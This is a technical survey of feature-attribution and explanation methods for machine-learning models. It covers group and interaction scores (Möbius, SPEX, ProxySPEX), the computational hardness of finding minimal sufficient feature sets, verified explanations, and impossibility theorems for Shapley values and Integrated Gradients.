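The insertion total can be proved to grow exponentially without a fitted curve. Scores of zero give a total of exactly 2·2^(d/3), so the minimum cannot be higher. The lower bound uses masks that keep all of B and all of A except possibly two chosen features. Each of the 2^(d/3) choices of what to keep from C gives four such masks, which keep both, one or neither of the two features. Under additive scores, the two features' joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. In the model, neither has an effect without the other, so the errors on the four masks add up to at least 1. The total is therefore at least 2^(d/3) once A has two or more features, and both bounds grow 1.26-fold per feature. The fitted curve cannot be exact, because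 it gives about 139 at d = 18, while scores of zero achieve 128.

However, the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the mean error per set falls. For insertion, it is at most 0.0005 at d = 18. The deletion result is more serious. For the model that needs all its features, scoring each feature 2/d gives a total error of 184,755 at d = 20, close to the fitted value, and a mean error of 0.18. This mean falls only in proportion to 1/√d.

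The mean does not show the failure that a user is most likely to notice. Most sets contain about half the features, and scores of 2/d predict roughly the right drop for them. But at d = 20, the same scores predict that removing one feature lowers the output by 0.1, when it actually lowers it by 1. You and colleagues conclude that models with one term per feature are "fundamentally incapable" of modelling high-dimensional data, which goes too far. They attribute the problem to correlated features, but their theorems contain no data distribution and establish only that separate scores cannot represent certain interactions.

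### Scores for groups

If the explanation can assign scores to groups of features, the error disappears. A group's score counts towards an insertion only when all its features are present, and towards a deletion as soon as any of them is missing. The model that needs all its features can be explained with one group, and the model with A, B and C with two. You et al. prove that for any polynomial whose terms involve m distinct groups of features, m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error.

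The number of groups can be very large even for simple models. A model that outputs 1 if any of ten features is present needs 1,023 groups, one for every non-empty subset. The theorem also gives no way to find the groups from queries.

Weiqiu You and colleagues avoid the search by building a new network. One trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features (about 39 patches for an image of 196). The original network makes a prediction from each group separately, and another trained component combines these predictions in a weighted sum. The weights show exactly how the new network combines its groups, but they do not show how the original network reached its decision on the complete image, or which of the 39 patches in a group mattered.

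Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, search for the groups in an existing model. Every function of d on-off features can be written in exactly one way as a sum of group scores, called Möbius coefficients. In their example, a sentiment model scores "Her acting never fails to impress" at +0.98, and masking "never" changes the score to −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a strongly positive one.

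The method uses group testing, because a group stops contributing when any of its features is missing. If K coefficients are non-zero and no group has more than t features, the number of queries grows like K·t·log d. The proof assumes that the groups are scattered at random and that t grows slowly enough with d. For the model that needs 20 features out of 1,000, K is 1, so this rate is similar to that of the halving search.

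However, Möbius coefficients are sensitive to noise. The coefficient of a ten-feature group is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in the outputs produce an error about 32 times as large in the coefficient.

### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the Möbius method fails in practice because of this noise, and replace the expansion with a Fourier expansion over masks:

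v(z) = Σ (−1)^|z∩S| F(S).

The sum is over all 2ᵈ sets of features, and |z∩S| is the number of features in S that the mask keeps. Each coefficient F(S) is an average over masks, so noise does not build up. For the product z₁z₂, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each single feature and 1/4 for the pair.

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small sets (low degree). It then works as follows.

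SPEX sorts coefficients into bins by first drawing eight random sets of features. For each of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose among these sets, it builds a mask that keeps the features belonging to an odd number of the chosen sets. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, or bins. Each bin is the sum of many coefficients F(S), an effect called aliasing. The bin that F(S) falls into depends on whether S shares an odd or even number of features with each of the eight sets. If 100 coefficients are large, each has a 68 per cent chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX runs this procedure on three different draws, so only about 3 per cent of the large coefficients share a bin with another large one in all three.

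A bin's value alone is not enough to identify the set S that produced it, so SPEX repeats all 256 queries with a fixed group of features flipped in every mask. Each such repeat, called a shift, reverses the sign of F(S) if S contains an odd number of the flipped features, and so gives one bit of information about S. Flipping one feature at a time would take 1,000 shifts. SPEX instead chooses the groups using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications, and needs only about 50 shifts to identify a set of up to five features. This is close to the minimum, because specifying five features out of 1,000 takes 43 bits.

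**Decoding.** A standard algorithm for BCH codes turns the pattern of signs into a set. With the published settings, success is guaranteed if the number of wrong signs plus the size of the set is at most five. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to recover a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is correct. A second decoder that weighs how clear each sign is can sometimes recover a set despite more errors. SPEX then estimates F(S), subtracts it from every bin that contains it and tries again, because removing one large coefficient may leave another alone in its bin.

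With three draws of 256 masks and about 50 shifts of each mask, SPEX makes about 38,000 queries at d = 1,000. The code that fits exactly 1,000 features uses 55 shifts plus the unshifted masks, which raises the total to about 43,000. Testing every set of five features directly would mean checking 8 trillion sets.

SPEX has no guarantee for real models, since Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work. It would also miss the model that needs 20 features. That model has one Möbius coefficient but about a million Fourier coefficients, each one millionth in size. Each SPEX mask keeps about half the features, so the chance that even one of the 38,000 queries returns a 1 is at most 4 per cent.

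### Results at different lengths

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA (questions whose answers draw on several articles) and DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage). The features were words or sentences, and the reviews ranged from 8 to about 2,000 words. The main measure, R², is the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts over 10,000 random masks.

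On short inputs, where methods that list every possible interaction can still run, SPEX was about as accurate as the best of them. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, Kang and colleagues also removed the features that each method ranked as most important. On the reviews, removing the features SPEX chose changed the output as much as removing those chosen by methods that consider pairs. On the other two datasets, it changed the output more than removing those chosen by any competitor. On longer inputs, only methods that give each feature a single score were fast enough to compare, and SPEX predicted the output better than they did on all three datasets, by up to 20 per cent. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

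This advantage depends on the number of queries. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, compared SPEX with a well-tuned Lasso at budgets of up to 8d log₂ d queries. Even at the largest budget, SPEX beat Lasso at finding influential features on only one of four datasets, the film reviews. They attribute this to too few queries, which is plausible at small d, where their budget is far below what the published SPEX settings require:

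| Features (d) | SPEX, published settings | Largest budget in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 23,000 | 3,100 |
| 128 | 27,000 | 7,200 |
| 256 | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| 512 | 35,000 | 37,000 |

It is less convincing for DROP, where the inputs had 256 to 512 words and the two budgets were similar. The comparison also used a different language model from the original DROP experiment, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

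### Using small interactions to find larger ones

ProxySPEX also assumes that when a set of features interacts, some of its smaller subsets do too. If three words matter together, for example, some pairs of those words should also matter. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning. For each set of features with a large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time and counted how often the remaining set also had a large coefficient. On average, it did more than 80 per cent of the time.

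Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier expansion itself. A product of three features has coefficients of equal size for all eight subsets of those features, so even a pure three-way interaction looks hierarchical. The assumption is therefore less informative about how language models work, but it is just as useful for the search.

The algorithm queries the model with about half of the input features masked at random, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. On sentiment and captioning, Butler and colleagues report the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Running time fell by less, about threefold for sentiment and fivefold for captioning. Across four datasets, the explanations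 were about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate than Lasso's.

The trees should have trouble finding two features that matter only as a pair, for instance when the output is 1 if exactly one of them is present. Neither feature predicts anything alone, so a tree that picks one feature at a time gains no accuracy by starting with either. SPEX can find such a pair because the pair corresponds to one large coefficient.

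Butler and colleagues also apply the method to interactions between training images and between attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method let them remove more heads than Lasso did.

### Are real models sparse?

The strongest evidence for sparsity comes from small inputs, where researchers can query every mask. In their 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues queried every mask for a breast-cancer classifier and two language tasks, each with about 20 features. A few thousand of the million or so Möbius coefficients were enough to predict the outputs almost perfectly, and most of the important ones belonged to small groups of features. The experiment doesn't show how the number of coefficients needed grows between 20 and 1,000 features.

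For longer inputs, Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients predicted the output as well as the full set of trees did. In the examples they used to study hierarchy, SPEX explanations reached an R² above 0.9. Such high accuracy on random masks leaves little variation for other interactions to explain, even though SPEX returns only sparse explanations and so could not have found a dense one. *SPEX* reports that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent of the coefficients are non-zero, but this is weak evidence of sparsity. With 1,000 features, a million non-zero coefficients would be an even smaller share, and far too many for SPEX to recover.

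There is also some evidence that sparsity is only approximate. SPEX builds on an earlier sparse Fourier algorithm that failed on every problem Kang and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that SPEX can also fail if the model is not sparse.

An explanation can also be accurate on half-full masks but miss a large interaction that affects the original input. Suppose 20 words together add 10 to the score of a complete text, but add nothing if any of them is missing. Over half-full masks, this interaction has a variance of about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a single word that adds 1. An explanation could leave out the interaction and still have an R² close to 1, but its prediction for the complete text would be wrong by 10.

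## Finding the smallest sufficient set of features

Instead of assigning scores, an explanation can name a set of features that is enough to keep the model's decision the same. A small set is usually more informative to the user than a large one, but an analyst may be unable to find the smallest set in a reasonable time, even with a complete description of the network.

### An example with four features

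Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, consider a model Φ whose d features and output are all 0 or 1. They call a set S δ-relevant for the input x if

P( Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S ) ≥ δ.

Here y agrees with x on the features in S, and a fair coin decides each of the others.

Suppose the model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 0 and x₄ is 1. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the output is 1 because of the first condition. If we fix only x₁, the first condition fails half the time and the second fails three quarters of the time. The output is then 0 with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. The other cases work the same way:

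| Features fixed | Probability that the output stays at 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 7/16 |
| x₁ alone, x₂ alone or x₄ alone | 5/8 |
| x₃ alone | 1/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₄ with x₁ or x₂ | 3/4 |
| x₃ with x₁ or x₂ | 1/2 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 1/4 |

At δ = 0.9, the smallest relevant set is {x₁, x₂}. At δ = 0.6, fixing x₁, x₂ or x₄ alone is enough. The feature x₄ qualifies even though it played no part in the actual decision, where the second condition failed because x₃ was 1. Fixing x₄ helps only because x₃ is randomly set to 0 half the time.

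The search is harder because fixing an extra feature can also lower the probability, as x₃ does. Suppose an analyst starts with all four features fixed and frees each in turn if the probability stays high enough for δ = 0.6. Freeing either x₁ or x₂ would lower the probability to 1/2, so both stay fixed. The analyst then frees x₃ and x₄ and ends with {x₁, x₂}, although x₁ alone would be enough. A second pass would correct this, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that even repeated deletion can stop at a set larger than necessary.

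Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, extend the idea to models with numerical scores. They measure the distortion of a set,

D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ],

and ask how many features it takes to keep the distortion below a limit ε:

R(ε) = min{ |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

The name comes from data compression, where the kept features correspond to the compressed file and the change in output to the loss. We can also fix the number of features at k and find the smallest possible distortion. In the example, this is 9/32 with no features, 3/16 with one and zero with two. For on-off outputs, the distortion is half the probability that the output changes, so the two definitions describe the same sets.

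### Why the search is hard

Checking whether a set is sufficient means finding the share of possible settings of the other features that leave the model's output unchanged. If ten of 1,000 binary features are fixed, the rest have 2⁹⁹⁰ possible settings. There is also an enormous number of sets to check.

Complexity theorists sort such problems into classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the length of the problem's description. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true, and a setting that does so is the proof. PP contains problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of all settings make a formula true. Checking a sample of settings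 may not answer this, because the true count could be one setting away from half. NP^PP contains the problems that one could solve by guessing a candidate and then getting the answer to any PP question about it in one step.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. This means that the problem is in NP^PP and that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP^PP.

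The proof translates a known NP^PP-complete problem, E-MAJ-SAT, into a search for a relevant set. E-MAJ-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's first k variables makes the formula true for most settings of the rest. An explainer can only choose which features to fix at their existing values, so the translation gives each of the k variables two copies, one equal to 0 in the input and the other equal to 1. Fixing a copy amounts to choosing its value for the variable. The free copy is random and may disagree with the fixed one. When any pair disagrees, the new model's output is a coin flip, so these cases don't affect which output is in the majority. When all pairs agree, the output is the original formula's value for the chosen setting. Two further steps move the threshold from one half to δ and ensure that the explainer gains nothing by fixing features outside the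 pairs.

### Approximate answers

A set is easy to check if the analyst accepts a probability slightly below δ. To tell a set that reaches δ from one that falls below δ − γ, the analyst can draw random values for the free features and count how often the decision stays the same. At γ = 0.1, by the bound of Wäldchen and colleagues, 220 draws are enough to be right at least two-thirds of the time, and about 1,400 are enough to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Neither number depends on the resolution.

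The search stays hard even with this tolerance. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size unless P = NP. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500, while simply selecting all the features guarantees a factor of 1,000. Even very loose guarantees are therefore intractable in general.

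In a small example with δ = 0.9, a SAT formula has ten variables, and each is replaced with an AND of seven copies. The model outputs 1 if the formula is true or if 10,001 additional features are all 1. The input is all ones.

If some setting makes the formula true, fixing all copies of the variables that equal 1 in that setting takes at most 70 features. Each of the other ANDs is then 0 with probability 127/128, so the output is 1 more than 90 per cent of the time. If no setting makes the formula true, only the additional features can produce a 1. Fixing all 10,001 is then necessary, because leaving one free lowers the probability of a 1 to 1/2. The smallest relevant set therefore has either at most 70 features or exactly 10,001. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 140 of the smallest size could tell these cases apart and so solve SAT.

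These worst-case results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every circuit. They also apply to neural networks as a class, because ReLU networks of moderate size can compute the hard circuits. But those circuits have a SAT problem built into them, and training on photographs has no obvious reason to produce one. Trained networks may therefore be easier than the worst ones, and Wäldchen and colleagues note that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. The theorems also describe how the work grows with d, so they can't be used to predict how long one particular photograph would take.

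They also assume that the analyst has the model's full description, so the limits on what T queries can reveal are a separate problem.

### Which models are easier

People often choose decision trees, which reach their output through a series of yes-or-no tests, because they are easy to read. At δ = 1, the decision must hold for every setting of the free features, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed. Deleting features one at a time therefore quickly finds a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed, but finding the smallest such set is already NP-hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that both tasks are hard when δ is below 1 and identifies restricted kinds of tree for which they are not.

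Approximation doesn't help much with trees either. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considers two kinds of tree. In the first, fixing a very small set of features almost always preserves the decision. In the second, any set that preserves it even occasionally must include nearly all the features. No polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two apart, unless SAT has an algorithm much faster than any now known. The hardness must come entirely from the search, since it is easy to check a set by adding up the probabilities of the tree's leaves.

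For neural networks at δ = 1, finding the smallest set is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, whose questions have the form "is there a set such that, for every setting of the remaining features, the output stays the same?" *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is still Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the remaining features can move only a limited distance from their original values.

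The smallest sufficient set is much easier to find in models without feature interactions. A neural additive model sums the outputs of small networks, each of which receives one feature. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient set for such a model takes only a linear number of calls to a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks. This works because the features' effects add up. Suppose a decision has a margin of 1, and changing feature A can lower the score by up to 0.9, while changing B, C or D can lower it by up to 0.3 each. Fixing A alone is sufficient, since the others can lower the score by only 0.9 in total. But an analyst who first lets A vary will find that the decision still holds, and must then fix B, C and D. No feature can be removed from that set, yet it is three times as large as the smallest. *Provably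 Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls the larger set subset-minimal and the smallest set cardinally minimal.

The problem also becomes easier if the explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Bassan, Huang and Katz average the probability of an unchanged decision over all inputs, and prove that fixing another feature can then never lower it. In the four-feature example, fixing x₃ lowers the probability at (1, 1, 1, 1) but raises the average over all 16 inputs from 51 to 58 per cent. Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal set, and does so in polynomial time if the model runs in polynomial time and the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. This is useful for choosing which features a model needs overall, but explaining a single decision, such as a refused loan, still requires solving the harder local problem.

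### Exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for a different reason. They are defined here from v(S), the average output when the features in S are fixed at their values in x and the rest are random. The d Shapley values add up to the output at x minus the average output over all settings, which in the four-feature example is 1 − 7/16 = 9/16. Anyone who could compute them exactly for a formula could therefore also count the settings that make it true. Counting solutions is the defining task of the class #P, and computing Shapley values is #P-hard in general.

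How quickly exact Shapley values can be computed for a simple model depends on whether this count is easy. It is easy for a decision tree, where a leaf three tests deep accounts for an eighth of all settings, and this makes TreeSHAP fast. It is also easy for linear scores. But if a linear classifier returns only whether the score passes a threshold, its Shapley values can be used to work out how many combinations of weights exceed that threshold. Counting those is #P-hard when the weights are large numbers, so computing the Shapley values is too, even for such a simple model.

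Sampling gives good estimates of Shapley values for any model with bounded outputs. There is no comparably reliable method for computing the smallest relevant set, even though such a set explains the decision more clearly than Shapley values do.

### A relaxation for real networks

Macdonald and colleagues respond to the hardness results with a heuristic called RDE, for Rate-Distortion Explanation. Instead of keeping or randomising each pixel, they give it a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and blend the original with a random replacement n:

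y = s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ n.

They then use gradient descent to minimise

D(s) + λ Σ sᵢ.

The distortion depends only on the mean and variance of the network's output. The method estimates these without sampling by treating the values entering each layer as Gaussian, computing the mean and variance after the layer, and passing a Gaussian with that mean and variance to the next layer. Neither this approximation nor the descent comes with a guarantee, because the layer values aren't exactly Gaussian and the descent may stop far from the best solution.

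RDE was tested on handwritten MNIST digits with a small convolutional network and on STL-10 colour photographs with the larger VGG-16. The test starts from random pixels, restores the original ones in order of their scores and measures the remaining distortion, averaged over 50 images. On the digits, distortion fell faster with RDE than with any of the seven methods compared, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. On the photographs, RDE reduced distortion fastest for the first pixels restored, but other methods did better after more of the image had been restored.

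The test somewhat favours RDE, because it measures the quantity that RDE was built to minimise. The results also don't show how close RDE came to the smallest possible set, because nobody knows how small that set is for these images.

### The replacement distribution changes the answer

Drawing replacement values by fair coin flips is a poor model of real data. In the four-feature example, suppose x₃ equals 1 in 90 per cent of the data and we draw its replacement with that probability. Fixing x₄ alone now keeps the decision with probability 0.325 instead of 0.625. Although the model and the decision are the same, no single feature is enough at δ = 0.6 any more, and {x₁, x₂} becomes the only relevant pair.

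When features are correlated, we must also choose whether to draw the remaining features conditionally on the fixed ones. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. If we draw x₂ conditionally on x₁ = 1, it is always 1, and fixing x₁ alone guarantees the decision. If we draw x₂ without regard to x₁, the probability of the decision stays at 5/8. The definition of Bassan, Huang and Katz conditions on the fixed features, while that of Macdonald and colleagues does not, so the two can give sets of different sizes for the same model and data.

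Macdonald and colleagues compared two Gaussian replacement distributions fitted to the training images. One treated pixels as independent, while the other included the main correlations between them. The maps were similar for a digit, but for a photograph of a dog the correlated version highlighted finer details, such as in the face. The correlated version also tracked correlations inside the network, so the choice of distribution may not fully explain why the maps differed.

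### Verified sufficient sets

Other researchers keep the guarantee but accept a set that may not be the smallest. They require the decision to stay the same under every change to the features outside the set, usually within a distance ε of the original values. The standard method tries removing one feature at a time from the set and uses a verifier to check whether the decision is still guaranteed. This takes about d verifier calls, each of which is a hard problem, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* warns that the result can depend strongly on the order in which features are removed.

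A verifier often works by computing the range of scores each class can take. In a toy network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), two of three features are fixed and the third may take any value from 0 to 1. One class then scores between 46 and 55 and the other between 15 and 22, so the decision can't change. To speed up verification, the paper's method merges neurons that behave alike and bounds the resulting error, so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. A set that fails the check on the smaller network may still be sufficient for the original, so the method gradually restores neurons and checks again. The paper also reports that most of the sets chosen by heuristic methods were not sufficient.

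*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves time across verifier calls by treating them as closely related problems that differ only in which features are fixed. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a deletion order by using bounds to discard irrelevant features, and they estimate how far the result could be from a minimal set. They report smaller sets and shorter running times than an earlier verifier-based method on "medium- to large-scale" networks.

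De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give detailed sizes and times. These are their averages on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with the allowed change in brightness levels out of 255:

| Network | Nonlinear units | Parameters | Allowed change | Features kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-50x2 | 100 | 157,000 | 2 | 204 | 14 seconds |
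| CNN-3 | 24,600 | 218,000 | 8 | 462 | 19 minutes |
| CNN-7 | 230,000 | 17.2 million | 16 | 733 | 1 hour 49 minutes |

The sets for the two larger networks include many features that the verifier left undecided when it reached its time limit. For CNN-7, it found that 467 of the 733 features could contribute to a changed decision and left the other 266 undecided. The earlier definition keeps undecided features fixed. Using that definition on CNN-7 took about seven hours per image and confirmed no features as necessary, because so few could vary that the verifier never found a change of decision. De Palma and colleagues let undecided features vary in later checks, which makes such changes easier to find.

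The sets are also large, averaging 457 of 784 pixels for CNN-7 on MNIST. CNN-3 and CNN-7 were trained to resist small changes to the input, which generally makes verification easier. The ordinarily trained networks in the study had at most 100 nonlinear units, and one as large as CNN-7 would probably take longer to explain than CNN-7 did.

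## When one attribution fits models that behave differently

Even with unlimited queries and computing time, a model's exact Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores might not determine how it behaves near the input. For example, OR and AND can have the same Shapley values, although switching off one relevant feature changes the output of AND but not OR. The problem can arise even when a model has a single feature, so high resolution isn't the cause.

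### Same score, different slopes

Suppose a lender's model uses only one feature, x. An applicant has x = 1, and the baseline is 0. With only one feature, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give it a score of f(1) − f(0). Here are four possible models:

| Model | Output for x below 0.8 | Output for x from 0.8 up | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | +1 |
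| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1.25x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 − 0.25x | x | 0 | +1 |

The feature x has an attribution score of 1 in models A, B and C. If the applicant raises x slightly, the output rises in A, falls in B and stays the same in C. In model D the score is zero, although D is identical to A for inputs close to the applicant's.

People sometimes read a score of zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 *Nature* paper by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival if their Shapley values were close to zero. A criterion is either in force or not, so it has no slope, but its Shapley value can still be zero when its effect depends on another criterion. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two criteria is in force, and 0 otherwise. When both are in force, each has a Shapley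 value of zero, even though dropping either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

### Four premises

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, which can be a distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

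For a model that is such a sum, the two conditions together leave only one possible score for feature j:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where Xⱼ is a draw from the baseline. The score compares the output at x with an average output elsewhere, and the slope at x doesn't enter into it.

The third premise is that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the applicant asks about values of x between 0.9 and 1.1, a baseline of 0 meets this premise but a baseline of 0.95 does not. With a baseline of 0.95, model B would get a score of −0.05, which reveals its downward slope. When the training data are the baseline, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough to meet the premise.

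The last premise is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that behaves in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and continues outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when the local behaviour is itself piecewise linear. Linear models cannot, and their attribution scores do determine their behaviour.

Under these premises, for any score and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both. To construct it, we fix the local behaviour first, then adjust the function outside the neighbourhood until its average over the baseline produces the desired score. The model's output need not depend on any other feature, so the same construction works for one feature or 50,176, and the theorem holds for any number of features d.

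### No better than guessing

A user who wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls with x can use a rule, possibly a randomized one, to turn the attribution score into an answer. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right across all models whose output rises with x, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance across all models whose output falls.

Models A and B have the same score, so the rule must answer "falls" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about B with probability p and right about A with probability 1 − p. Therefore

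specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of one half, and always answering "falls" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In the worst case, no rule that uses only the attribution can improve on this trade-off.

The result describes the worst case because both measures take the lowest chance over every model in the class. A rule could fail on model B and still be right about most models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't rule this out, and give an average-case result and experiments in response.

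### Average models and trained networks

For the average case, they take the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the score with the sign of the slope at x = 1. They state that the signs disagree between 25 and 50 per cent of the time whenever the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.87 or 0.87, the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above about 4, so the signs disagree 31 per cent of the time.

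But the proposition needs a further condition. A fixed baseline of 0.8 also meets the stated condition, since its square is 0.64, but the signs then disagree only when a is between 0.50 and 0.56, about 2 per cent of the time. The result holds if the baseline averages zero.

The experiments used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess, protein location and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each. Average test accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 per cent on the seven classification datasets. They then explained 20 test examples per network and used the scores for two tasks:

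- For recourse, they moved one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and asked which direction gave the higher average output.
- For spurious features, they asked whether moving the feature made the output vary more than 80 per cent of comparable changes did.

They tried 40 cut-offs for turning scores into answers and plotted true positives against false positives. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, all the methods were close to guessing.

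The recourse test probably makes SHAP and Integrated Gradients look worse than they are. It treats a score above the cut-off as a recommendation to raise the feature. But in a linear model, a feature with weight w, value x and baseline b has the score w(x − b), so a feature below its baseline gets a negative score even if raising it would raise the output. If the baseline is the average of the data, about half the examples are below it, and the test performs at chance even on a linear model. Dividing the score by x − b would recover w exactly. The effect of the sign of x − b would also help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, because x − b is then never negative. The recourse results are good evidence against a common way of reading the score's sign, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information.

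The image results are also puzzling, because a network usually responds almost linearly to a small change in one pixel, so gradients should predict the response well. Bilodeau and colleagues found that with smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output exactly the same, so the response to a single pixel may have been too small for the experiment to measure reliably.

### Gradients and direct questions

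The gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For the four example models, it gives the correct slopes of +1, −1, 0 and +1. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that we can always use gradients, but not complete and linear methods, to tell whether a sufficiently small change in a feature matters.

This claim about gradients needs a restriction on the models. The proposition fixes the size of the change before choosing the model, and a piecewise-linear model can be flat at x but rise steeply within that distance. Its gradient at x would then be zero even though the change affects the output. The claim holds if the slope changes by at most K per unit of x. Gradients can then distinguish average slopes below ε/2 from those above ε, provided the change in x is at most ε/(2K). Complete and linear methods can still fail on such models if the baseline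 is far enough from x for the function to change direction between them.

Some restrictions on the model also help complete methods. If a lender requires its model never to change direction as x increases, models B and D are no longer possible. A score of 1 then guarantees that raising x won't lower the output. But A and C are still possible, so the applicant doesn't know whether raising x would help.

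Bilodeau and colleagues propose several remedies, the most reliable of which is to define the question precisely and test it by querying the model directly. In their example, the model has a slope of at most 1, and the question is whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5 per cent can change its output by more than 1 per cent. Testing about 20,000 random settings of the ten pixels detects such an effect with a probability of over 90 per cent and never gives a false alarm.

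The number of queries doesn't depend on d, since all the other pixels stay fixed, but it grows exponentially with the number of pixels being varied. By the same formula, one pixel takes about five queries and 20 pixels take about 200 million. A higher-resolution photograph of the same watermark can therefore take many more queries to test. The user can avoid this by asking a narrower question with only one quantity to vary, such as what happens if the whole watermark gets darker by the same amount.

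### Equally good models, opposite rankings

In a preprint, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different kind of result, about ranking features by their overall importance to a model. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
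- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, a different meaning from completeness for Shapley values.

They also assume the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

To prove the theorem, suppose one model gives income a higher score than the debt-to-income ratio, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models. The argument needs only two features and still holds when others are added, so the theorem does not depend on d.

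The proof uses neither correlation nor accuracy. They matter only for whether good models satisfy the Rashomon property. The strongest argument that good models do satisfy it relies on symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping them in the model's input gives an equally accurate model with the two features' scores reversed. This requires the features to be interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than high correlation.

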